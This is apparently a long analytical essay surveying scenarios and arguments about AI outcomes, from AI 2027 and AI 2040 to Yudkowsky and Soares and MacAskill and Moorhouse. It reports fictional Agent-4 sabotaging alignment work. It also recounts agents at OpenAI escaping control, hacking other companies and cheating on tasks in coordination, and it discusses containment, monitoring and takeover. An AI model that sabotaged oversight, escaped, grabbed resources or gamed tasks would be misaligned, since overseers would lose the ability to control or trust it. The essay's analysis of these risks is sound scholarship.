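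That chance matters to him because it affects how much difference extra effort makes. He pictures the probability of success as a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the bottom and top and steep in the middle. A given amount of effort multiplies the odds by the same factor anywhere on the curve. The table shows the effect of work that doubles the odds.

| Chance of success before | Chance after the odds double | Gain |
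|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 95% | 97% | 2 points |

Someone who puts the chance of success at 1% may reasonably think that only a miracle would help, and look for brilliant people with strange ideas. Karnofsky thinks the odds are already high enough that alignment research, security, monitoring and even good relations with regulators all improve them. This assumes that partial progress helps. If safety needed a complete solution, half of one might achieve nothing.

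He observes that most successful human projects look like "dumpster fires" from close up, and that a bednet with holes can still prevent malaria. A reader of *Success without dignity* was less hopeful, objecting that society doesn't seem to be getting better at fixing the problems its inventions create. The reader cited social media and the food industry's part in obesity. People have gone decades without solving either problem, which may be the more worrying comparison if AI allows less time for correction.

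### Using early AI to align later AI

Karnofsky's route depends on AI doing much of the safety research. *AI 2027* shows how this might work in the slower of its two endings. Researchers at a fictional company, OpenBrain, find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is sabotaging alignment work. A committee of company executives and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down. The company brings in outside experts, cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, and questions the copies separately. The copies contradict one another, and the company shuts the model down.

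Its replacement, Safer-1, is less capable and still misaligned, but it has to reason in English that people can read. The researchers try different training methods on it and read its reasoning to see which goals each method produces. That gives them Safer-2, which is aligned and still reasons in readable English. People can't follow the reasoning of the next model, Safer-3, but Safer-2 can, so Safer-2 helps them check that Safer-3 is safe. Safer-3 then designs Safer-4, a superintelligence.

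This plan is attractive because no human ever has to understand a superintelligence directly. People only have to build the first trustworthy system, and each system then helps check a slightly more capable one. But the safety of the whole chain depends on people being right to trust the first system. By the time of Safer-4, AIs have written most of the tests and most of the argument that the model is safe. The alignment team would not discover a mistake until it was too late, though in the story there isn't one. The scenario's authors don't recommend this ending, and in a passage quoted in *AI 202X* they call its technical assumptions about alignment "optimistic".

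They also leave control of the AIs with a small committee, whose members monitor how the others use them. The outcome is a success mainly in that humans are still in charge. Within a few years, many diseases have cures and there is little poverty, but there is also a superintelligent surveillance system and a tiny group of people more powerful than any billionaire.

### A slower plan

In July 2026 several of the same people published a scenario that they do recommend. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", starts with a world heading for superintelligence in 2030 and describes how the United States and China could delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes co-author Thomas Larsen calling the current course a "really scary status quo". He wants the final stretch of development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

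Under the plan, the two governments agree to track down nearly all advanced AI chips (Alexander says 98.5%) and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They let AI progress up to a shared limit, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s, they pause AI progress when the AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and have the AIs spend years working on alignment. Whether governments could agree to this and keep to it is a separate question.

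The AIs that do this research might be misaligned, so the plan relies at first on containing them. They work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers also deliberately create some misaligned systems to study how they behave. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a true superintelligence, so the plan forbids building one until the alignment problem is solved.

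In an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo explains why he thinks this will take years. Because a misaligned AI might hide its goals, developers can't simply wait for faults and fix them. They will probably have to stop several times and redo some training. He doubts that human researchers alone could finish in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, thinking at 100 times human speed, could do it in a few years.

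Going too slowly also has dangers. Arms treaties tend to collapse, and a government that had hidden 1.5% of the world's chips might build a superintelligence in secret after a little over a decade. Better chips and methods would also make dangerous systems easier to hide. The plan is therefore meant to make progress reversible. If the deal breaks down, for example, the governments destroy the data centres built since it began, so that a new race wouldn't start from a more dangerous position. The long pause resembles MacAskill's viatopia in this respect.

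Life would still change quickly during the pause. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037, and a citizens' dividend supports everyone else. Alexander argues that enthusiasts for rapid progress would get more than they currently expect, including a cure for cancer by 2035, because AI at this level creates a "massive surplus that can satisfy everyone". If he overestimates what such AI can do, the plan would offer less to the people who have to wait, but the danger it guards against would probably be smaller too.

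### Options and odds

Drexler thinks that people who want to influence the outcome spend too much time debating its probability. In *AI Options, not 'Optimism'*, he distinguishes spectators, who estimate the odds, from participants, who start from a successful outcome and work backwards to find what it requires, as an engineer does when designing a bridge.

In his view, every future worth planning for includes superintelligence that people can steer, so plans for those futures can assume its help with other problems. For example, a hostile AI could exploit any flaw in the world's software. Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, but doing this for all important software would be far too much work for people. Steerable superintelligence might make it feasible, so it would be a mistake to reject the option because today's programmers couldn't do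 it.

This is useful advice for finding plans, but it can mislead people who have to choose between them. Suppose a fast plan has a 50% chance of producing steerable AI and a slower plan has a 75% chance. If they succeed, the fast plan leads to a future worth 100 points and the slower plan to one worth 80. Someone who looks only at success would choose the fast plan. But if failure is worth nothing, the slower plan has the higher expected value, at 60 points to 50. Participants need to know how their choices change the odds, even if they don't need to agree on a single p(doom).

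A reply to Drexler, *AI optimization, not options or optimism*, questions whether superintelligence would remain a tool. It argues that people can confidently control a narrow system, but that the more general a system is, the more it resembles an agent under their command. Drexler would address this by organising even very capable AI into structured workflows in which no single system can act without constraint. These workflows would still have to compete with agents that are simpler to use.

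### What "well governed" means, and what a story can prove

These writers ask for very different things from governments and companies, and each of them also relies on some things that governance can't guarantee.

| Account | What good governance involves | What else has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A coalition of democracies keeps the lead in AI and shares the benefits with countries that support it | AI speeds up science as much as he hopes, and rivals accept the offer |
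| *Success without dignity* | Imperfect testing, security and monitoring, without unusual foresight | Aligning human-level AI turns out to be fairly easy |
| *AI 2027*, slower ending | Officials and executives stop a suspect model and concentrate American computing power in one project | The later safety tests are sound, and nobody on the committee seizes power |
| *AI 2040* | The United States and China verify shared limits, publish AI research and spread access widely | The deal lasts, and the contained AIs do honest research |
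| *AI Options, not 'Optimism'* | Institutions build secure software, transparency and strong defences | People can steer superintelligence |

Some of these policies conflict. Amodei wants democracies to gain military superiority, while *AI 2040* has the two leading powers move forward together. In *AI Prospects*, Drexler warns against betting the future on winning an arms race. A government can't follow all of this advice at once, so having several hopeful accounts is not in itself a reason for more hope.

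A more general objection is that describing a success doesn't show that it is likely. Detail makes a story easier to imagine, but each added detail is another thing that could turn out differently. A coherent story can still weaken the claim that success is impossible and show which steps need work. Karnofsky mostly uses his story this way. He argues that a takeover is a fairly specific event, so people who are certain of it should bear the burden of proof. That is a fair reply to certainty, but lasting human control is also a specific outcome, and his argument doesn't show which of the two is more likely.

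The most detailed stories aren't meant as forecasts of success. The *AI 2027* team first wrote the ending in which humanity loses control, because it seemed the most plausible, and then rewrote the hopeful one several times. Rodriguez and Cox report that the *AI 2040* team gives its plan, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. Together these figures imply a chance of about 4–17% that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe. The world might also succeed in some other way, but Kokotajlo expects overall that people won't solve the problems in time. Of his reasons for publishing the plan anyway, the one Alexander remembers best is that it could serve as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes another policy, people can ask where it leads and whether that is at least as good.

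## The case that a good outcome requires conditions we are unlikely to meet

Kokotajlo's plan relies on contained AIs to help align their successors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have much less hope for such plans. In September 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim roughly what the title says, with two conditions that Yudkowsky gives in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*: the builders use "anything remotely like current techniques" and understand AI about as well as people do now.

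Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, describes a book in three parts: an argument, a story that gives one example of how disaster might happen, and proposals for what to do. The argument is roughly that developers grow AI rather than design it, and that training doesn't let them choose its goals. On this view, most goals leave no room for people, a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, and nobody could correct the first serious failure.

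Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this reflects a gloomy temperament. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they say they are more enthusiastic than most people about nuclear power, genetic engineering and many other technologies. They expect a wonderful future if humanity avoids wiping itself out. AI worries them because no other technology thinks for itself, plots to escape or builds more powerful technology.

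### Growing an AI without choosing its goals

A language model consists of billions of numbers. Its developers write a program that repeatedly adjusts those numbers slightly in whatever direction improves the model's score, a process called gradient descent. The developers never write the numbers themselves, and can't tell what the model will do by reading them. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that experts who claim to understand AI usually mean that they understand the training process, and that people know very little about how the resulting model works inside.

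Few specialists dispute that the inner workings of AI models are poorly understood. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems are "grown more than they are built". In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares the work to raising a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* reports that when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president in 2023 that recent advances had "resolved" the problem, researchers at the leading companies who study the insides of models publicly rejected the claim. So far, their field can explain how models represent some concepts and carry out some simple tasks.

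Yudkowsky and Soares also need the claim that developers can't reliably choose an AI's goals, because people can sometimes get what they want from things they don't understand. Breeders, for example, produced gentle dogs before anyone knew about genes. Training rewards behaviour, and many goals can produce the same behaviour until circumstances change. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of arguments for AI catastrophe, describes some small cases in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to treat the keys as a goal too. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on a comparison with evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but produced people who use contraception.

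### Whether an AI would leave room for people

In *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss whether a superintelligence with goals that nobody chose might still keep people around. Some horses survived the arrival of engines because they were still useful, and others because particular people loved them. Yudkowsky and Soares think people couldn't stay useful to a superintelligence, because it could get more from the same matter and energy by rearranging them. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they point out that a human and a chess program together now play worse than the program alone. They also argue that an AI that wanted a variety of opinions could design minds that differ more than people do and use less energy.

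The remaining possibility is affection, but they expect an AI not to care about people "even a small amount". The conclusion that everyone dies depends heavily on those words. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use the rest of the solar system would give up very little by leaving the planet alone, and it might do so if it cared about people even slightly. The argument therefore requires that training leave an AI with almost no concern for people, which is a much stronger claim than that training leaves it with the wrong goals.

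*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* compares people who hope AI will spare us to someone about to drink poison who hopes a brilliant doctor will find a cure that merely leaves them paralysed. If even the miraculous outcome is bad, the case against drinking is stronger. This is a good reason not to build the AI, but it doesn't show that everyone would die.

### Why they call it an easy prediction

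Yudkowsky and Soares think a flourishing human civilisation in a world run by superintelligence is too specific an outcome to come about unless something powerful is aiming for it. In the supplement, they compare it to a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. People could write hundreds of stories in which this happens and hundreds in which it doesn't, but nobody should conclude that the odds are about even. The comparison is their reply to the many readers who hear hopeful stories about AI from one side and frightening ones from the other, and settle on a middling probability.

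They can be confident about the outcome while knowing little about how it would come about, much as anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without predicting its moves. The book's story ends with a superintelligence that uses stars for fuel and boils the oceans to cool its machines. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* calls each of these technologies speculative. They think it is much easier to predict that a superintelligence would push its technology close to the limits of physics, whatever form that technology took.

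The whale example doesn't account for developers aiming for a good outcome. Most arrangements of wood are not chairs, but chairs are common because carpenters make them. The likelihood of a good future depends on how well training can aim at it, so the prediction is easy only for someone who already accepts that developers can't choose an AI's goals. This is also the main weakness of arguing that a good outcome is unlikely because most possible goals are bad.

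### How far an AI would go for power

The mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers came to these arguments late. His *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) sorts the debate into layers, starting at the bottom with the objections that occur to people at once, then the standard answers, then replies to those answers, and so on. He recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, but it was never released. His main argument then was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now places his objections from that time in the bottom layer, among the kind that make people who know the subject roll their eyes. He found the book better than he had expected and useful for organising his thoughts, but he remains too uncertain to urge any particular view of the risk.

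MIRI answers the objection about wants much as others answered Pinker, by saying that behaviour is enough. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's case that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, claims only that a superintelligence is very likely to exhibit goal-oriented behaviour.

Thorstad criticizes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument that AI will seek power, but the criticism applies to the book as well. He grants that power would help an agent achieve almost any goal. He argues that it doesn't follow that the agent would pursue power, let alone enough to disempower humanity for good. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

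A lot depends on how badly misaligned an AI is. One that set slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. In Thorstad's view, the argument needs an AI that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one with some other goal that can grow until it outweighs that concern. Suppose an AI counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of a million points and each star it controls as a gain of one. People are safe from it while it can control only a thousand stars, but not once it can control two million. If each extra star were worth less to it than the last, the total might never get that high. The prospect of technology near the limits of physics matters because it makes the available gains enormous.

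Thorstad doubts that training will produce anything so extreme. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the trials. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He thinks most examples of agents learning strange goals involve very simple systems, and that training on many different situations narrows the range of possible errors.

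In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) responds to such evidence by arguing that a superintelligence will always understand what people want, and that the problem is what it prefers. He adds that lending a man ten dollars doesn't show whether he can be trusted with a billion, because he can work out when stealing is worthwhile.

Events at OpenAI in 2026 support part of that answer. The anniversary post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and to obtain computing resources and internet access. Models of that generation could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong as well as GPT-4o could. But stealing resources to do better on a task is far from seeking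 permanent control of the world, and Thorstad says nobody has established that last step.

### Whether a superintelligence would win

The claim that a superintelligence would win a conflict is partly true by definition. The open question is whether AI will get that far ahead of the people and machines opposing it. Bensinger and colleagues expect AI to pass quickly through the human level, as it did in the board game Go, where within a year programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. But Go is a favourable case for fast progress, because a program can practise against itself millions of times without waiting for anything in the physical world.

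In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes one way a conflict with AI could start. A misaligned system escapes its developers' computers and spreads across the internet like a virus, and then nobody can unplug it. He treats how much damage it could then do as a separate question. An AI that had copied itself widely would still need a way to defeat armies and survive without human workers.

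It would also face other AIs, which Narayanan and Kapoor rely on for protection. Yudkowsky replies that superintelligences would be clever enough to bargain with one another and get close to a Pareto optimum, an arrangement in which none of them could gain without another losing. If none of them valued people, leaving the Earth and its sunlight to humanity would be a waste that they could agree to avoid. This conclusion again depends on the AIs' goals, because if even one powerful AI did value people, it could bargain for their survival.

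### Only one try

Yudkowsky's post on irretrievability mainly defends the claim that humanity gets only one try at superintelligence, meaning that a sufficiently bad failure would leave nobody to try again. He illustrates the difficulty with two space probes and a war.

Engineers built the Viking 1 lander to accept new software by radio so that they could fix problems after it reached Mars. In November 1982, after it had worked there for six years, its battery was failing, and they sent an update to manage it. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction. An error could likewise disable the switch for turning off an AI, or the method for retraining it, that people would need to correct the error. The AI might also disable them deliberately.

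In 1993, NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser vapours had probably leaked past a valve and built up in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the relevant physics and chemistry extremely well, but none of its ground tests reproduced those eleven months. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence will differ from a laboratory AI far more than space differs from a vacuum chamber. He also argues that AI researchers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its own.

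France had also learned from experience when it built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts meant to prevent a repeat of the First World War. Its generals expected an army to need at least three days to cross the forested Ardennes, which would give them time to respond. In 1940 the Germans got through faster, and France fell. Yudkowsky uses this example to argue against people who take comfort in gradual AI progress. The German invasion was also gradual, in that battalions crossed the border one after another, but France couldn't have rebuilt its defences in between.

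Several researchers think this framing undervalues practice. A reader's comment under the post collects their responses to a 2022 version of the claim. Paul Christiano accused Yudkowsky of equivocating between the claim that alignment has to work on the first critical try and the claim that nobody can learn anything about it from earlier experiments and failures. Sam Marks suggested that AIs may attempt deception before they are good at it, and Carlsmith suggested that people might catch AIs attempting a takeover and learn from that. Yudkowsky says he never denied that experiments help. In his view, researchers can learn from AIs too weak to kill anyone, but they then have to apply those lessons to AIs strong enough to do so, and he doubts that the lessons will carry over well.

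Once both sides have said this, they still disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will hold for stronger ones. As another reader points out, the post gives no estimate. Its examples show that a project can fail despite excellent preparation, but not how often, and some probes succeed. Yudkowsky also doesn't argue in the post against using AIs to help align other AIs, which is the basis of Karnofsky's hopes. He mocks the idea by comparing it to kidnapping a German infant and asking him how to beat Germany once he is old enough to know but too young to lie, and says the difficulties would need a separate post.

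Another objection compares the situation to a war, in which both sides get one try and one of them usually wins. An AI attempting a takeover would also be doing something new and difficult, and it might fail. But one reader who makes this comparison also doubts that a failed takeover would lead to lasting protection against the next, so humanity might have to win many times and an AI only once. Another reader calculates the odds. If the risks are independent and the *n*th attempt carries a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of disaster, the chance of surviving a hundred attempts is about 1%. If the risk falls faster, as 1/(*n* + 1)², the chance of surviving any number of attempts stays above 50%. Humanity would therefore have to reduce the risk quickly from one attempt to the next, or stop making attempts.

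### Which premises carry the conclusion

Jakub Kraus titled his review of the book for the legal publication Lawfare *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). The argument depends on some of its premises much more than on others.

The case would be no weaker if people understood the AI models they have grown much better than it assumes. Researchers might come to understand models fairly well and still be unable to give them particular goals. It also matters little whether a superintelligence would win in an afternoon or over several years, as long as nobody could stop it. Yudkowsky complains about critics who assume his argument requires an instantaneous victory.

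This case depends on the claim that developers can't choose an AI's goals. If training usually produced real concern for people, even imperfectly, then the whale comparison, the prediction about bargaining AIs and the expectation of total indifference would all fail. The case depends almost as much on the claim that failure is irreversible. One reader of Yudkowsky's post notes that if an AI only games its tests or behaves erratically in new situations, people can survive the failure and repair it. Disaster requires a failure that produces a schemer, an AI that secretly wants power.

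### What would change their minds

The book's claim is conditional, so it could stop being true if the conditions changed. Yudkowsky and Soares think that with much more time, humanity could become able to build superintelligence safely. Yudkowsky explains roughly what that would involve by comparing it to a space mission, where engineers start with a design that should work according to well-understood science and then take enormous care to make it work in practice. If AI researchers had a design of that kind, his main objection would lose its force. He says critics could also answer him directly by arguing that the change from today's AIs to ones able to kill everyone will be smaller than the change from NASA's test chambers to space, but he considers that argument absurd.

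These are demanding standards, and good behaviour by present models doesn't meet them. The AI company Mechanize therefore charges, in an essay reposted as *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, that no evidence could refute the case. Yudkowsky holds that there is no harmless way to test a lethal level of superintelligence, so the lack of a decisive test comes from the situation and not from his theory. That is a fair answer, but it also means that no safe experiment can show whether a superintelligence would be friendly or hostile, so near-certainty that it would be hostile has to come from reasoning alone. Some of the premises are easier to check. Researchers can find out whether they are getting better at giving models the goals they intend, and whether what they learn from one generation of models holds for the next.

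### Why they want a halt

If developers can't choose an AI's goals, can't test it safely at the level that matters and can't recover from a serious mistake, extra care by one company doesn't help much. Its tests would miss the important failures, and a less careful company could build the same thing. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the only course with good odds is for governments to agree by treaty to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. Yudkowsky compares the present situation to asking aerospace engineers to make a contagious virus that would make everyone immortal. Competent engineers would refuse, because nobody knows what such a virus would look like. He thinks scientists understand ageing much better than they understand how language models think.

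One of Yudkowsky's readers objects that a ban would also have to work on the first try. If some developers evade a ban, it can sometimes be repaired before anyone builds a superintelligence, an advantage over a failed attempt at alignment. But a ban that collapsed suddenly after years of hidden progress might leave no time for repair. Another reader would stop AI development at about the human level, where a mistake might produce a new criminal organisation or a very capable computer virus, bad enough to serve as a warning but not to end humanity. The AI Futures Project's plan includes a pause at a similar point. On Yudkowsky's view, the plan's weakness is that lessons from human-level systems might not hold for a superintelligence.

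The case for a halt doesn't require his level of confidence. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, he and Soares say that someone who thinks the chances are about fifty-fifty already has far more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response. At those odds, the argument depends less on their premises than on whether a halt would work and how much harm it would do, including any delay to cures.

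Gowers applied similar arithmetic to a much smaller undertaking when Jacob Tsimerman asked him to advise the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Tsimerman is a mathematician who announced just after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026 that he was turning to AI safety. Gowers reasoned that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. Tsimerman readily admits that a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more than mathematicians could. Gowers agreed to join. He was less worried than Tsimerman, but he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and with so much at stake he wanted more people to think about it.

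## The case that we may survive and still miss most of what was possible

Gowers counts the lives lost if AI kills everyone, while William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more concerned with what happens if it doesn't. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, they argue that humanity could survive, grow rich and live happily, and still end up with a small fraction of the value it could have had. They call a future "mostly-great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best feasible one.

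Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a future that achieves most of what was possible to sailing to an island. The voyage is easier if the island is large and close, but a good crew might find even a small and distant one. They argue in one essay that the island is small, meaning that few possible futures are that good, and consider in its sequel whether people could reach one anyway.

### What could be wrong with a happy world

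Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is common-sense utopia, a world of a hundred billion free and happy people. The description leaves several decisions open, and they think getting any one of them wrong could eliminate most of such a world's value.

One decision is how to treat digital minds, meaning computer programs that have experiences. They might greatly outnumber people. If people could own them like other software, digital minds might be far worse off than they could have been, even if they never suffered. It may also be wrong to own such a being, however much it enjoys its work. If digital minds instead had full rights, they could soon decide every election, because their population could grow much faster than the human one. If human values have some special importance, we could also lose most of what matters this way.

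Another difficulty is that moral views disagree about population size. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, a hundred billion people around one star would have a tiny fraction of the value of a galaxy full of people. Critical-level views count a life as an improvement only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, so a vast population of happy but very short-lived digital beings could be worse than none.

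People would also have to divide up space. If whoever reaches a star system first can keep it, a few owners might end up with nearly everything. If everyone alive gets an equal share, many shares will go to people who waste them or use them to do harm. Some environmentalists might want to keep other star systems as a nature reserve, but people who prefer a planet of happy lives to bare rock would see this as an enormous waste.

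People living in a future that missed most of what was possible might not notice that anything was wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and that even the victims often didn't see these as wrong. Tens of billions of farm animals now live in misery every year. A future society could go further and design its children to be content.

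These examples show that no policy is safe on every moral view, but not that a happy world would be a failure on any particular view. Someone who mainly wants people to live as they choose, for instance, may not see a small population as a loss. To conclude that great futures are rare, Moorhouse and MacAskill also have to show that mistakes like these lose a lot of value on most plausible views.

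### Multiplying five factors

Mistakes do the most damage if the value of the future is a product of several factors rather than a sum, because high scores on some factors then can't make up for a very low score on another. For example, a world of happy, free people who are all copies of one person might be worth very little if variety matters. MacAskill describes a future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average score is 0.78, but the product is about 0.02.

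In Moorhouse and MacAskill's simple model, the value of the future is the product of *N* independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 1/2, so the product averages (1/2)^*N*. With five factors, the average is 1/32, or about 0.03, and the 99.9th percentile is about 0.48. They use that percentile here as the best feasible future, and only about 1.5% of futures reach half its value. Their formal definition uses the 99.99th percentile, which would raise the benchmark to about 0.64 and lower the share to about 0.6%.

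The assumption of independence is hard to believe. It implies that a society that handles four of the issues well is no more likely than any other to handle the fifth well, but a society with honest politics, good science and time to think would probably do better on all five. At the opposite extreme, all five scores could be equal, set by a single random number between 0 and 1. The value of the future is then that number to the fifth power. The average value is 1/6, and about 13% of futures reach at least half of the best possible value.

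| Number of factors | Average value, independent factors | Share reaching half of the best, independent factors | Average value, factors moving together | Share reaching half of the best, factors moving together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 6% | 0.25 | 21% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1.5% | 0.17 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.4% | 0.09 | 7% |

With five factors, dropping the independence assumption makes mostly-great futures more than eight times as common, even though no factor is any easier to get right. Most futures still fall well short, because a score of 0.8 on every factor gives a product of only 0.33.

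The range of scores matters as much as their independence. The model assumes that society is as likely to score below 0.1 on an issue as above 0.9. If each score were instead equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.8 and 1, the average future would be worth about 0.59, even with five independent factors. The model illustrates well how moderate failures can combine into a large loss, but it provides no evidence about how likely those failures are.

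### Why most moral views are hard to satisfy

Moorhouse and MacAskill also make a more general argument that doesn't depend on this model. They ask what share of futures would be mostly great according to each moral view if people made no more effort than today to bring about the best ones. They call a view "fussy" if that share is very low, say below 1%, and "easygoing" if many futures qualify.

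On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. To achieve most of it, a civilisation would have to spread much further and also put most of its resources to something close to their best possible use. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses are far better than nearly all others.

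Their evidence for this is thin. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they suspect he was exaggerating. They also cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Intensity isn't the same as value, and human memories are weak evidence about minds that nobody has built. But a linear view would be hard to satisfy even if the best uses of resources were only several times better than typical ones, rather than thousands of times better.

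Many people would reject linear views because they imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is much better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. A bounded view avoids this implication by putting a ceiling on value, so that each addition counts for less as the total approaches the ceiling. It might seem that a civilisation could then easily achieve most of the possible value.

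If value has a ceiling, whether humanity could easily achieve most of what is possible depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which probably contains a great many other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. A smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range, so each improvement humanity makes would add about as much value as the last. For most of the possible value to be easy to achieve, the ceiling must apply only to the difference humanity makes and be low enough to reach.

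Even this may not be enough if the view counts good and bad things separately, with a limit on each. Suppose that common-sense utopia, which occupies one star system, gets halfway to the upper limit, and that an equal amount of misery gets halfway to an equally distant lower limit. Civilisation then spreads to all 10^22 stars within reach, and one part in 10^22 of its resources produces misery. The same fraction of the world's present wealth, about $400 trillion, would be a few millionths of a cent. Yet it amounts to a star system's worth of misery, which subtracts half of the maximum value. Because the good things are already close to their limit, adding more of them can't make up the loss, and the future falls just short of being mostly great.

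Raising the limits doesn't solve the problem. If it took a million star systems to get halfway to the maximum, much more misery would be tolerable on this view, but common-sense utopia would be worth only about a millionth of the maximum. If misery counts for more than an equal amount of happiness, as many people believe, the view is even harder to satisfy.

A view that subtracts bad things from good ones before applying the ceiling is probably easygoing, since a huge civilisation could contain a lot of misery and still come close to the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that a tiny change could then make an absurd difference. If misery in a million galaxies exactly cancelled out the happiness elsewhere, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. If the view also sets no limit on how bad misery can be, a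 small risk of a terrible future could make extinction preferable.

These difficulties are real, but linear views also have implications that are hard to accept, including the preference for almost certain extinction. Someone who finds it obvious that common-sense utopia would be a great success can reasonably keep believing it and conclude that nobody has found the right theory yet.

Anyone unsure which view is right needs a way to combine them. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. Weighting the three views equally gives an average of 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. They reject this method because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion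 times larger than people had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the linear view's influence on ordinary choices to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd. The methods they prefer give linear views more influence. But they call comparing value across views "very thorny", and their conclusion depends partly on such comparisons.

### Aiming at a small target

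People can hit a small target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) considers whether future people would likewise aim at the best futures.

Most people with power would have to reach the same view of what is good, be right about it, and care enough to act on it. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought even a global dictator might do this. Moorhouse and MacAskill are doubtful. People with different ideas of a good life agree about health and wealth today because these help with almost any goal, but if they could redesign minds and bodies, some would choose endless bliss and others a life of achievement. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and views that are close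 now may move far apart as they do more.

AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning. But people would choose their own AI advisers, and might pick ones that already share their outlook, as politicians do with human advisers. Great wealth might also make people more generous once they had satisfied their own wants, but the present evidence for this is weak. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

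Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument concerns moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks. If it is true, people might discover the moral facts but find them too strange or demanding to act on. If it is false, nothing would lead people with different starting points to exactly the same conclusion. The argument is weaker if realism is true, because people who learned that something really was good might well want it. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that realism makes convergence more likely.

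### Trade, threats and concentrated power

They have more hope for trade between people who still disagree. Suppose most people want common-sense utopia, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and each group would get almost everything it wanted. People could also share resources. Someone who values bliss and someone who values wisdom could build a society with both. A minority that cared about digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them better.

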